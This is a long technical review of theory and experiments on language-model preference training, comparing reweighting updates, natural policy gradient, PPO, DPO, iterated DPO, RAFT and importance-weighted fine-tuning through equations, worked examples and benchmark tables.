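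π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · A(y) )

The advantage differs from the reward by the same amount for every response, so this is the reweighting update with β = 1/η. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the same result for sequences of decisions, where the score is the advantage of each action. IRO's single-token update has that form.

The table applies one step of each kind, with η = 1, to the three-response example from the background section.

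| Response | Starting probability | Change in logit, ordinary | New probability, ordinary | Change in logit, natural | New probability, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.37 | −0.70 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 1.30 | 0.53 |

After three ordinary steps the probabilities are 0.19, 0.33 and 0.49, close to the result of one natural step. The difference is much larger when the best response is rare. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses with rewards 0 and 2, and the better one starts at a probability of 0.001. Exact reweighting takes four rounds to raise that probability above one half, while ordinary gradient ascent takes about 250 steps. In practice, both methods learn from samples, which would rarely include the better response at first.

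Weighted fine-tuning can act like a policy gradient step or a full reweighting update, depending on how many gradient steps it takes per round. The first step changes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the current one. In the example, these differences are −0.32, −0.01 and 0.33. This step resembles the ordinary policy gradient, and the two become proportional for large β. Training until the network matches the target gives the full reweighting update. DAR takes only four gradient steps per round, so it probably behaves more like an ordinary gradient method than its derivation suggests.

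Adding a penalty of strength β for leaving a fixed reference policy changes the natural step to

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp( η · r(y) )

This update has the same form as the targets of DAR and WIND. At η = 1/β, it reaches the optimum π* in one step from any starting policy that gives every response some probability. With smaller η, each step multiplies the differences in log-probability between the policy and π* by 1 − ηβ, so the error falls exponentially.

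### A guarantee for exact scores

Suppose the reward is exact and never changes, and let y* be the best response. After T rounds of reweighting, the policy π_T is the same as after one round at β/T. It therefore maximises E[r] − (β/T) · KL(π ‖ π_0), where π_0 is the starting policy. A policy that always answers y* cannot score higher on this objective. That policy earns r(y*), and its KL divergence from π_0 is log(1/π_0(y*)), so

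E_{π_T}[r] − (β/T) · KL(π_T ‖ π_0) ≥ r(y*) − (β/T) · log( 1/π_0(y*) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so removing it from the left side keeps the inequality true. The shortfall in average reward is therefore at most

r(y*) − E_{π_T}[r] ≤ (β/T) · log( 1/π_0(y*) )

In the three-response example with β = 1, the bound after two rounds is 0.80 and the true shortfall is 0.24. After ten rounds, the bound is 0.16 and the true shortfall is below 0.0001. The bound is loose because it must also hold when the second-best response is almost as good as the best.

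The bound depends only logarithmically on coverage, but a language model may give the best single text a starting probability of 10^−20. With β = 0.1 and three rounds, the bound is then 1.5, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof also works for a group of good responses. If the starting model produces such responses 1 per cent of the time, three rounds bring the average reward to no more than 0.15 below the group's average.

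Ordinary gradient ascent has a guarantee of the same form. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, with exact gradients, the shortfall falls as 1/t after t steps. The constants in the two guarantees can still be very different, as the comparison of four rounds with 250 steps shows.

The proof relies on the fact that exponential weights multiply across rounds. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran et al., 2024) uses the same fact to align a model first for helpfulness and then for safety. The second stage starts from the helpful policy and multiplies each probability by exp(λ · safety/β), where λ is the importance of safety. The result is the optimum for both scores together, and the order of the stages doesn't matter. This works only with the usual KL penalty, because other divergences do not produce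 exponential weights. Wachi and colleagues carry out each stage with DPO or a similar method, so the network only approximates the two multiplications.

Scores that change with the policy, such as SPPO's win probabilities, need a different argument, which is why SPPO's guarantee covers only the average policy.

### What errors in the scores do

If every estimated reward is within ε of the true one, the bound grows by 2ε, and extra rounds alone do not reduce this amount. Refreshing the scores each round can reduce it, because the final policy depends on the sum of the scores from all rounds, and independent errors in that sum partly cancel. Over T rounds, the typical error in the average score then falls by a factor of √T. If the same reward model is used every round, its errors repeat and do not cancel.

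Large steps make errors harder to correct. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that as η grows, the update approaches a greedy choice of the action with the highest value, whether that value is exact or estimated. Suppose a faulty reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1.3 and 1.2. A greedy step would give B all the probability, and no later reweighting could raise C's probability above zero. One round at β = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.22, 0.49 and 0.29, so a better reward model could still correct the mistake in the next round.

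In optimisation theory, larger steps have faster proven convergence rates when the values are exact. Reweighting is a case of policy mirror descent, where each step maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for leaving the current policy. The review *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes how natural policy gradient can converge exponentially fast, either by increasing the step size over time or by regularising the objective with an entropy term, which has an effect similar to the KL penalty above. IRO's theorem instead uses shrinking steps and gives a slower rate.

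A reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, so theorems multiply its average error by a coverage constant, which bounds how much more likely a response can be under the policy than in the data. The guarantees for DPO and for methods that sample from the current policy differ mainly in this constant.

### When the network has too few parameters

A language model with seven billion parameters cannot set the probability of 10^470 responses separately. For small changes, the link with natural gradients still holds. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that when β is large, the parameters that maximise the penalised reward are approximately

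θ* = θ_0 + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · ∇E[r]

This is a natural policy gradient step from the starting parameters θ_0, using a generalised inverse when the Fisher matrix F is not invertible. The network cannot reproduce the reweighted distribution exactly, but this step gives its best approximation near θ_0.

DPO can give a different answer, and Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that has three responses and a single parameter, θ. The probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so the policy can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. Each response starts with probability one third, and the rewards are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0.

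Suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. DPO fits those comparisons by raising θ, which makes the second response, which is the best, less likely. At β = 10 the average reward falls from 1.00 to about 0.97. Maximising the penalised reward lowers θ instead and raises the average to about 1.02. Weighted fine-tuning on samples from the starting policy has almost the same effect, because the second response appears in those samples and gets the largest weight.

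DPO fails here even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, DPO would move the policy in the right direction. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds free variables to account for the part of the reward that the network cannot express. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback scored 39.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1 for DPO and 25.4 before training. The gain suggests that the extra variables help, but MMLU-Pro measures how well a model fits preferences only indirectly.

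### Forward and reverse KL divergence

For larger changes, the outcome also depends on whether training minimises the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), as weighted fine-tuning does, or the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), as PPO's objective does.

Suppose a prompt asks for a European capital and its country, and a very limited model has to choose the two words independently. The target gives most of its probability to two correct answers. Minimising each divergence produces these distributions:

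| Answer | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Rome, Italy | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Paris, Italy | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Rome, France | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Minimising the forward divergence keeps both cities and both countries in use, but 47 per cent of the answers are wrong. The reverse divergence mainly penalises answers that the target rarely gives, so minimising it cuts the wrong answers to 8 per cent but almost eliminates Rome. Real language models can easily match a city to its country, but the same trade-off applies to patterns they cannot represent.

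Ji and colleagues argue that this limit matters in practice. A reward model scores finished responses, while a language model must choose one token at a time, and they cite a proof that such language models cannot represent every reweighted distribution. Their result that DPO minimises the forward divergence applies to a generalised form that compares K responses at once, with the reward model's exponential weights as labels, as K approaches infinity. Ordinary DPO compares two responses and labels one the winner, so the result describes its tendency rather than its exact behaviour.

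They also tested both divergences. In a task that rewarded GPT-2 Large for writing positive film reviews, generalised DPO achieved less reward for a given KL divergence when K rose from 4 to 8. EXO, their method for the reverse divergence, approached a stable result as K grew. They then trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries with the supervised model's. EXO's summaries won 88.5 per cent of these comparisons, and generalised DPO's won 70.0 per cent.

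PPO won 77.0 per cent, although its objective corresponds to the reverse divergence too, so the direction of the divergence cannot explain all of EXO's lead. Generalised DPO is also only a rough stand-in for weighted fine-tuning, because it compares probabilities within a group and does not directly make the best responses more likely.

### What theorems say about PPO

PPO developed from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which strictly limits the KL divergence of each step. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) notes that a natural policy gradient step closely approximates a small TRPO step. TRPO is therefore close to the reweighting update for the idealised softmax policy.

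PPO replaced the strict limit with clipping, which takes less computation but gives less control. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), clipping does not define a true trust region, and a step can go arbitrarily far beyond the clipping range. Once a token's ratio has passed the limit, clipping does not pull it back, and in a neural network, gradients from other tokens can keep pushing it further.

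Theorists have proved convergence for several versions of PPO. *Beyond the Boundaries* explains that clipping fits a framework called mirror learning, which guarantees that an idealised algorithm improves at every step and converges. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) reports that convergence rates were already known for TRPO and for PPO with a KL penalty, but not for clipped PPO. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) proves that the best policy found in T iterations of a generalised clipped method approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof covers both separate parameters and neural networks, but it applies to a modified version of PPO's objective.

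*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows why clipping need not prevent convergence. At the start of each iteration, every ratio equals 1, well inside the clipping limits, so the clipped and unclipped objectives have the same gradient. For a control method that samples actions from a normal distribution, the paper proves that the smallest squared gradient in K iterations shrinks as 1/K. The proof assumes exact averages instead of sampled ones.

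A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* describes a chain of decisions in which an agent earns a reward only at the end. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at every point, the gradient for a chain of about 600 states is smaller than 10^−71, even though the policy is far from optimal. A language model faces a similar problem if only a few long answers earn any reward and it almost never produces them. Reweighting doesn't solve this, because it also needs to sample a good answer before it can reinforce one.

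In language model training, clipping may matter less than these proofs suggest. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that changing the clipping range had little effect on results and that clipping stabilised training less well than a KL constraint.

### Coverage and DPO

DPO reaches π* if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network can represent π*, and unlimited comparisons cover every response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, examine what happens when the comparisons do not cover everything. They distinguish two conditions:

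- Under global coverage, no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does.
- Under local coverage, the same limit applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

DPO provably needs global coverage, while local coverage is provably enough for standard RLHF with a bounded reward model. In the counterexample for DPO, the reference policy produces two responses and never a third. Suppose the rewards implied by DPO's learned policy are 0.05 too low for both of the responses that the reference produces. At β = 0.1, the probabilities of those responses are then 39 per cent below their correct values, and the missing 39 per cent goes to the third response. The learned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore infinite, because the reference never produces that response.

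This error does not affect DPO's loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards, and that difference is correct. RLHF avoids the problem by sampling from the policy being trained and penalising unlikely responses directly. Song and colleagues prove that if no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β.

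Exact reweighting avoids the error too, because a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one round can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(1/β), so the policy that supplies the samples always covers the next target to within that factor. Weighted fine-tuning has only part of this protection. Its loss rises when probability moves to responses outside the data, but moving 1 per cent raises the loss by only about 0.01, however bad those responses are.

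For language models, the difference between the two conditions is less clear. A softmax network gives every text some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but C can exceed 10^470. The local constant can also be huge. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20, which allows a policy to raise a response's probability from 2 in a billion to almost 1. The weakness in DPO is real, but how badly a given model will fail can't be predicted from the theorems.

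Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the GPT-4 win rate from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, averaged over three runs. Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons, as in iterated DPO. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) supports this approach, arguing that a dataset collected in advance can rarely cover enough of the responses that the strongest models need to learn from.

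Shifting probability to unseen responses can also be useful. In one example from Song and colleagues, shared features place the second of three responses halfway between the first and third. If the data shows only that the second beats the first, DPO learns to prefer responses further in that direction, so it favours the third most. If all three start out equally likely, moderate training gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data become less likely, which is the right outcome if the third is the best but a serious failure otherwise.

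*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the two methods have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy strongly favors the worse response. For example, if it makes the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, and the better one's reward is 1 higher, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 still makes the worse response about 37 times as likely.

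The claimed difference between the methods does not arise when the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. With unlimited data, DPO then fits the probability that each response wins, and the resulting policy has the same ratio of 37 to 1. The methods diverge if the same response in a pair always wins, because DPO can then lower its loss by widening the gap between the two responses without limit. The example still shows that a strong penalty preserves many of the reference policy's bad preferences in RLHF, DPO and a single reweighting round.

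### Iterative self-rewarding

Repeated rounds could in principle make a model less dependent on its starting point. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) studies this for models that supply their own reward, which it takes to be the log-probability that the current policy gives a response. The exact reweighting update then raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, so each round shifts probability toward the responses that were already most likely.

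This reward contains no information about human preferences. In the three-response example at β = 1, one round changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A second round raises the probability of A, the worst response, to 0.87.

Fu and colleagues measure the quality of the starting model by κ_0, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely response. κ_0 is large when the model spreads its probability over many responses. For example, if no token has a probability above 0.9 and responses are 100 tokens long, κ_0 is at least about 38,000. They count a round as a failure on a prompt if the new policy gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less. For the hardest problems, they prove that one round with n samples fails on at least a share of prompts proportional to √(κ_0/n), ignoring logarithms and the size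 of the model class.

For T rounds, they prove an upper bound on the share of prompts where the policy gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less. Apart from logarithms and constants, it is

( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the best and second-best responses, and c is the lowest probability of a favourite response on any prompt in any round. The dependence on κ_0 is in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each extra round divides this term by 3.3. The overall error then falls as 1/√n.

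Iteration helps much less than this suggests. Because c covers every round, including the start, κ_0 cannot exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, even after a single round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. A low-confidence starting model still makes the bound large because it makes c small. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy, and its most concrete version covers only linear softmax models, which are far simpler than the transformers developers train.

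## Independent comparisons with PPO and DPO: sample efficiency and stability

The theorems in the previous section don't give a usable estimate of how much data or computation a real language model needs, so comparisons with PPO and DPO have to rely on experiments. Most results so far, such as DAR's lead over PPO and SPPO's lead over iterated DPO, come from the researchers who introduced each method and also tuned the baselines. Other studies compare whole families of methods or examine repeated rounds of training in general, but few are fully neutral because several also propose their own method.

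### Measures of efficiency and stability

"Sample efficiency" can refer to at least six costs, and a method may save on one while spending more on another.

| Cost | What it counts | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Judgments by people or AI judges | DAR reportedly needed half as many as online preference methods |
| Reward queries | Calls to a trained reward model | VAR makes 64 for a batch of eight examples |
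| Generated tokens | Text that the policy writes during training | RAFT with K = 32 writes 32 responses for each one it trains on |
| Training steps | Gradient updates | DAR makes four per round |
| Memory | Networks and optimiser data held at once | For seven billion parameters, PPO needs about 280 GB and weighted fine-tuning 126 GB |
| Cost of each answer | Computation once the model is in use | IRO develops 16 candidates per answer |

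Iterated DPO can fit a preference model to the same human labels that ordinary DPO uses, then use it to rate new responses. This takes more generation and computation than ordinary DPO but no extra human work. If the result is better, iterated DPO uses labels more efficiently, though it may still use computing time less efficiently.

"Stability" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that results vary little across random seeds or across settings such as β. It can also mean that the policy stays close to the reference policy in KL divergence, or that training avoids collapse, a sudden loss of quality or variety. A policy that steadily learns to exploit its reward model can look stable on a plot of reward, and may reach the same bad result with every seed.

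### PPO, DPO and iterated DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, tried to explain why DPO did well on academic benchmarks while leading products such as ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. They compared PPO, DPO and iterated DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on dialogue and safety and for Code Llama 34B on programming.

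| Measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: rate of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Programming: introductory problems (APPS) | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming: contest problems (CodeContest) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

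PPO had the best result on every measure except the rate of safe answers, where it was 0.4 points behind. Its lead over iterated DPO in dialogue was modest. When GPT-4 compared their answers, PPO won 36 per cent of the time, iterated DPO won 28 per cent, and the rest were ties.

On the safety task, DPO's results depended heavily on which pairs it trained on. Each pair's label favoured the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The DPO model in the table trained without the pairs with two safe responses, so it lost the data that taught helpfulness. A version that kept those pairs and dropped only the ones with two unsafe responses scored 2.46 for helpfulness but gave safe answers only 80.8 per cent of the time. Starting from the same model, PPO scored 4.47 for helpfulness and gave safe answers 99.6 per cent of the time.

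On the contest problems, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved nothing after one training pass over existing correct and incorrect programs. DPO's tendency to move probability to responses outside its data may have contributed. Xu and colleagues reproduced that tendency in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised one response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the comparisons did not cover it.

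Iterated DPO avoided a total collapse but still left the model worse at programming than before. The model wrote five programs for each introductory problem, and the researchers labelled them using test cases. When all five failed, they used a correct program from the dataset as the preferred response. That program did not come from the current policy, so training lost part of the benefit of fresh sampling. PPO's success also depended on model size. With the seven-billion-parameter Code Llama, the PPO-trained model solved 29.4 per cent of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0 per cent.

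PPO's performance depended heavily on its settings. With a batch size of 64, PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the advantages raised it to 38.1, larger batches to 42.3, and a moving reference policy to 44.4. A researcher who tried only the first version would have concluded that PPO damages the model. This is the most useful result for judging later papers, because it gives good reason to distrust a large lead over PPO in a paper that describes little tuning, including some of the leads in earlier sections.

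The moving reference policy is a running average of the trained policy's parameters, much like J-BOND's anchor. It makes PPO more like iterated reweighting, where each round measures distance from a recent policy instead of the original one.

### RAFT against policy gradient methods

Iterated DPO was the only iterated alternative to PPO in that study. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with PPO, GRPO and iterated DPO on mathematics problems. Two of its lead researchers, Xiong and Dong, also led the work that introduced RAFT, so the evaluation is not independent. However, the team reports tuning the batch size and learning rate for every method.

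A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Because there was no learned reward model, the policy could not exploit errors in human or AI preferences. The results therefore show how the algorithms behave when the reward is reliable, and may not carry over to preference training.

In each round, the policy generated four responses to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained on every response with the highest reward for its problem, normally all the correct ones. A new version, RAFT++, added PPO's probability ratios and clipping. The comparison also included Reinforce, a policy gradient method with no value function, which raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. The table shows accuracy averaged over three benchmarks.

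| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

PPO beat iterated DPO, as in the 2024 study, but plain RAFT almost matched PPO, and RAFT++ beat PPO on both models. Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy over 16 answers per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers. They don't report how much results varied across training runs, so the 0.2-point gap between RAFT++ and GRPO on the Qwen model could easily be due to chance.

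The training curves differed more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed down after about 100 rounds, and eventually fell behind. Both methods generate 4,096 responses per round with the same settings, so RAFT++ needed less generated text to reach the same early scores. It also trains on fewer responses. If a quarter of the responses are correct, RAFT++ trains on about 1,024 of them, while GRPO can use every response to a problem that has both correct and incorrect ones. A developer with a small budget could reasonably prefer RAFT++, while one with the budget for a long run would prefer GRPO.

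The slowdown coincided with a loss of variety in RAFT++'s outputs. The entropy of its policy fell much faster than GRPO's, and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose faster early in training. A policy is less likely to discover better approaches if it always tries the same one. Xiong and colleagues conclude that wrong answers help maintain exploration.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that RAFT is a policy gradient method with a reward of 1 for selected responses and 0 for the rest. RAFT's first step on a batch therefore has the same average direction as Reinforce's, as with the positive and negative weights in the VAR section. The two methods differ only in noise and in later steps.

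Easy problems may account for part of the difference. When all four responses to a problem are correct, RAFT still reinforces whichever approaches were sampled, while GRPO gives them zero advantage and so learns nothing from them. Consistent with this, removing problems whose responses were all correct or all wrong made Reinforce's entropy more stable.

Training only on correct answers does not have to cause a rapid loss of entropy. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, while leaving the lower one at 0.8, kept the entropy of RAFT++ more stable and improved its later results. Clipping was essential, as Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT did worse with unclipped probability ratios than with no ratios at all.

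### When wrong answers help

The same study is relevant to the dispute over negative weights in the VAR section. Reinforce improved substantially when training skipped problems on which all four responses were wrong. Every response to these problems gets a reward of −1, so training lowers the probability of all four without any example of what to write instead. Skipping problems on which all four responses were correct made little difference.

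Reinforce-Rej, which skips both kinds, scored 56.4 per cent on the Qwen model and 28.5 per cent on the Llama model, about the same as GRPO. Xiong and colleagues therefore attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to ignoring groups in which every response is wrong.

One of their own tests complicates this explanation. Subtracting each group's average reward also gives responses zero weight when the whole group is wrong, so it should remove their harmful effect. But this change did not improve Reinforce, and its KL divergence grew, so something besides the filtering must affect the results, perhaps the way each variant scales its updates.

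These findings support a narrower position than either side of the dispute takes. Negative weights did harm when every answer in a group was wrong, but methods that compared wrong answers with correct ones in the same group had the best final scores.

### Weighted fine-tuning without fresh samples

RAFT still generates new responses every round. If weighted training on a fixed dataset worked as well, developers would only need to generate the data once. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) analyse how close ordinary supervised training comes to achieving this.

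They start by writing the expected reward of the trained policy π_θ as an average over responses from the policy π_ref that produced the data. They then apply the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x to the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

E_{π_θ}[R] = E_{π_ref}[ (π_θ/π_ref) · R ] ≥ E_{π_ref}[ R · log π_θ ] + constant

If R is 1 for a good response and 0 otherwise, the right side is, apart from constants, the objective of supervised training on the good responses. Supervised training on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides are equal when the policies are identical, but the bound loosens as the policies diverge. When the ratio x is 2, 1 + log x is 1.69, and when x is 10, it is 3.30.

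Importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT) keeps the bound tighter by weighting each response by q/π_ref, where q is a slightly older copy of the policy being trained. As training makes a response more likely, its weight grows.

For example, in a problem with two actions, the left action succeeds half the time and the right action always succeeds. The data comes from a policy that picks each equally often, so the successful examples contain twice as many right actions as left ones. Supervised training on these examples produces a policy that chooses right two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With iw-SFT, the policy eventually always chooses right.

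This gain is the same as that from repeated rounds of data collection, but the method generates no new samples. Weighting old samples by q/π_ref lets them stand in for samples from q. If q is updated only after the policy fits its weighted data exactly, the probability of the right action rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89, just as it would if each round collected new data.

The simulation breaks down once the policy has moved far from its data. If the policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response just 1 per cent more likely, the weight of that response rises by a factor of about 21,000. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth the weights, which stops them from dominating training but makes the simulation inexact. The method also keeps an extra reference model in memory, which reduces the saving that makes weighted fine-tuning attractive.

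Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, trained with iw-SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, scored 66.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 56.7 per cent after supervised training on the same data. It scored 64.1 against 60.6 on graduate-level science questions and 94.8 against 94.4 on the easier MATH500. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point gain amounts to three more correct answers. Xiong and colleagues left this test out of their study because its results were noisy.

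The experiment also tests the theory only loosely. A Gemini model wrote the solutions, and its token probabilities were unavailable, so Qin and Springenberg used the starting Qwen model as π_ref. Most of the other scores in their comparison come from earlier publications, and they did not train the same model with online reinforcement learning. They also compared iw-SFT on simulated robots with published results for reinforcement learning from fixed data, and it trailed the best method on all three tasks with mixed-quality data.

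Two later papers that propose competing methods found smaller benefits or none. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.13 per cent on MATH500 after iw-SFT and 8.65 per cent after ordinary supervised training. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), iw-SFT trained much like the paper's own method but ended with lower performance. That paper's formula weights each token separately, and in Qin and Springenberg's tests the per-token version did slightly worse than the whole-response version on two of the three benchmarks.

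Mu and colleagues' comparison of DRIFT with the online method UFO is a closer test because both methods used the same base models and training problems. The overall averages reported earlier were nearly equal, but DRIFT led UFO on mathematics, by 1.0 point with Qwen and 1.3 with Llama, and trailed it on general reasoning, by 0.3 and 2.2 points.

Part of UFO's lead on general questions may come from guessing. Both methods penalise repeated answers, but UFO suppressed repetition more strongly. A model that never repeats an answer can solve any four-option question within five attempts, even if it knows nothing about the subject. Mu and colleagues found examples of such guessing.

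In the timing test from the SPR section, each method ran for 200 training steps of 128 examples on four GPUs. The test therefore measured how long a training step takes, not how long a method takes to reach a given accuracy. DRIFT's steps were faster, so a developer could run more of them in the same time.

### Fresh responses or a better preference model

Iterated DPO usually outperforms DPO trained on a fixed dataset, and researchers often attribute this to its use of fresh responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, point to another difference, the separate preference model that iterated DPO usually trains to label the new responses. Ordinary DPO learns preferences only through the policy's own probabilities.

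A controlled test used a large reward model in place of human judges. DPO and iterated DPO received the same labelled pairs, started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Each win rate below is the average of the win rates against the starting model's answers and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate | Training time |
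|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | – |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | – |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |

Iterated DPO made better use of the labels but took almost three times as long. It overtook ordinary DPO only in the third round, so a comparison after one or two rounds would have favoured ordinary DPO.

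Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, isolates the effect of the preference model. It trains a preference model on the existing pairs, then runs DPO on the same pairs with softer labels. For example, the target might be an 80 per cent chance that the first response is better, instead of a certain win. DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterated DPO without generating new responses. Iterated DPO remained almost five points ahead in this test, although the paper's abstract calls the two methods' performance comparable. Its use of new responses may explain much of the remaining gap.

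The separate preference model also predicted the true preferences more accurately than the DPO policy did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the preference model's simplicity helps, since it reduces each response to a single score, while a policy's implied reward is a sum over the probabilities of all its tokens. When they randomly flipped the labels, the DPO policy could memorise them but the preference model could not.

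The reweighting methods VAR, RAFT and IRO all use a separate reward model, and ordinary DPO does not, so part of their advantage over DPO may come from better scores rather than from how they update or sample from the policy. Adding DP3O as a baseline would help separate these effects.

A preference model trained on poor data can also do damage. Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels and repeated the experiment.

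| Method | 30% of labels reversed | 45% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 40.9% | 19.3% |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 44.2% | 12.8% |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 54.4% | 11.3% |
| DP3O | 59.6% | 39.9% |

Extra rounds still helped at 30 per cent, but at 45 per cent every round made the policy worse, and by the third it won only 17 per cent of comparisons with the model it had started from. Each round trained the policy on the responses that the faulty preference model ranked best and worst in each new set, and treated those rankings as certain. Any iterated method that relies on a learned scorer faces this risk, whether it uses the scores in a DPO loss or as exponential weights.

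The noisier setting has more label noise than typical human data. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If independent mistakes caused all their disagreement, roughly 16 per cent of the labels would be wrong.

### Reward errors across rounds

When a reward model's mistakes come from limited data, collecting new comparisons between training rounds can correct them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this for PPO in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, each time collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts and training a new 70-million-parameter reward model. A seven-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth, so they could measure how far the small model's scores departed from it. They ran most settings with eight random seeds, far more than most studies of these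 methods.

In the first round, the true reward rose and then fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model passed about 200. That fall did not recur in later rounds, and the small reward model's scores moved closer to the true ones. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues then varied what carried over from one round to the next. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little at first but became more competitive with models of 160 million parameters.

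Results also depended on where the policy started each round, and restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had exploited a faulty reward model. In one such setting, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though a new reward model was trained every round. Starting from a point between the previous round's starting model and its final policy gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

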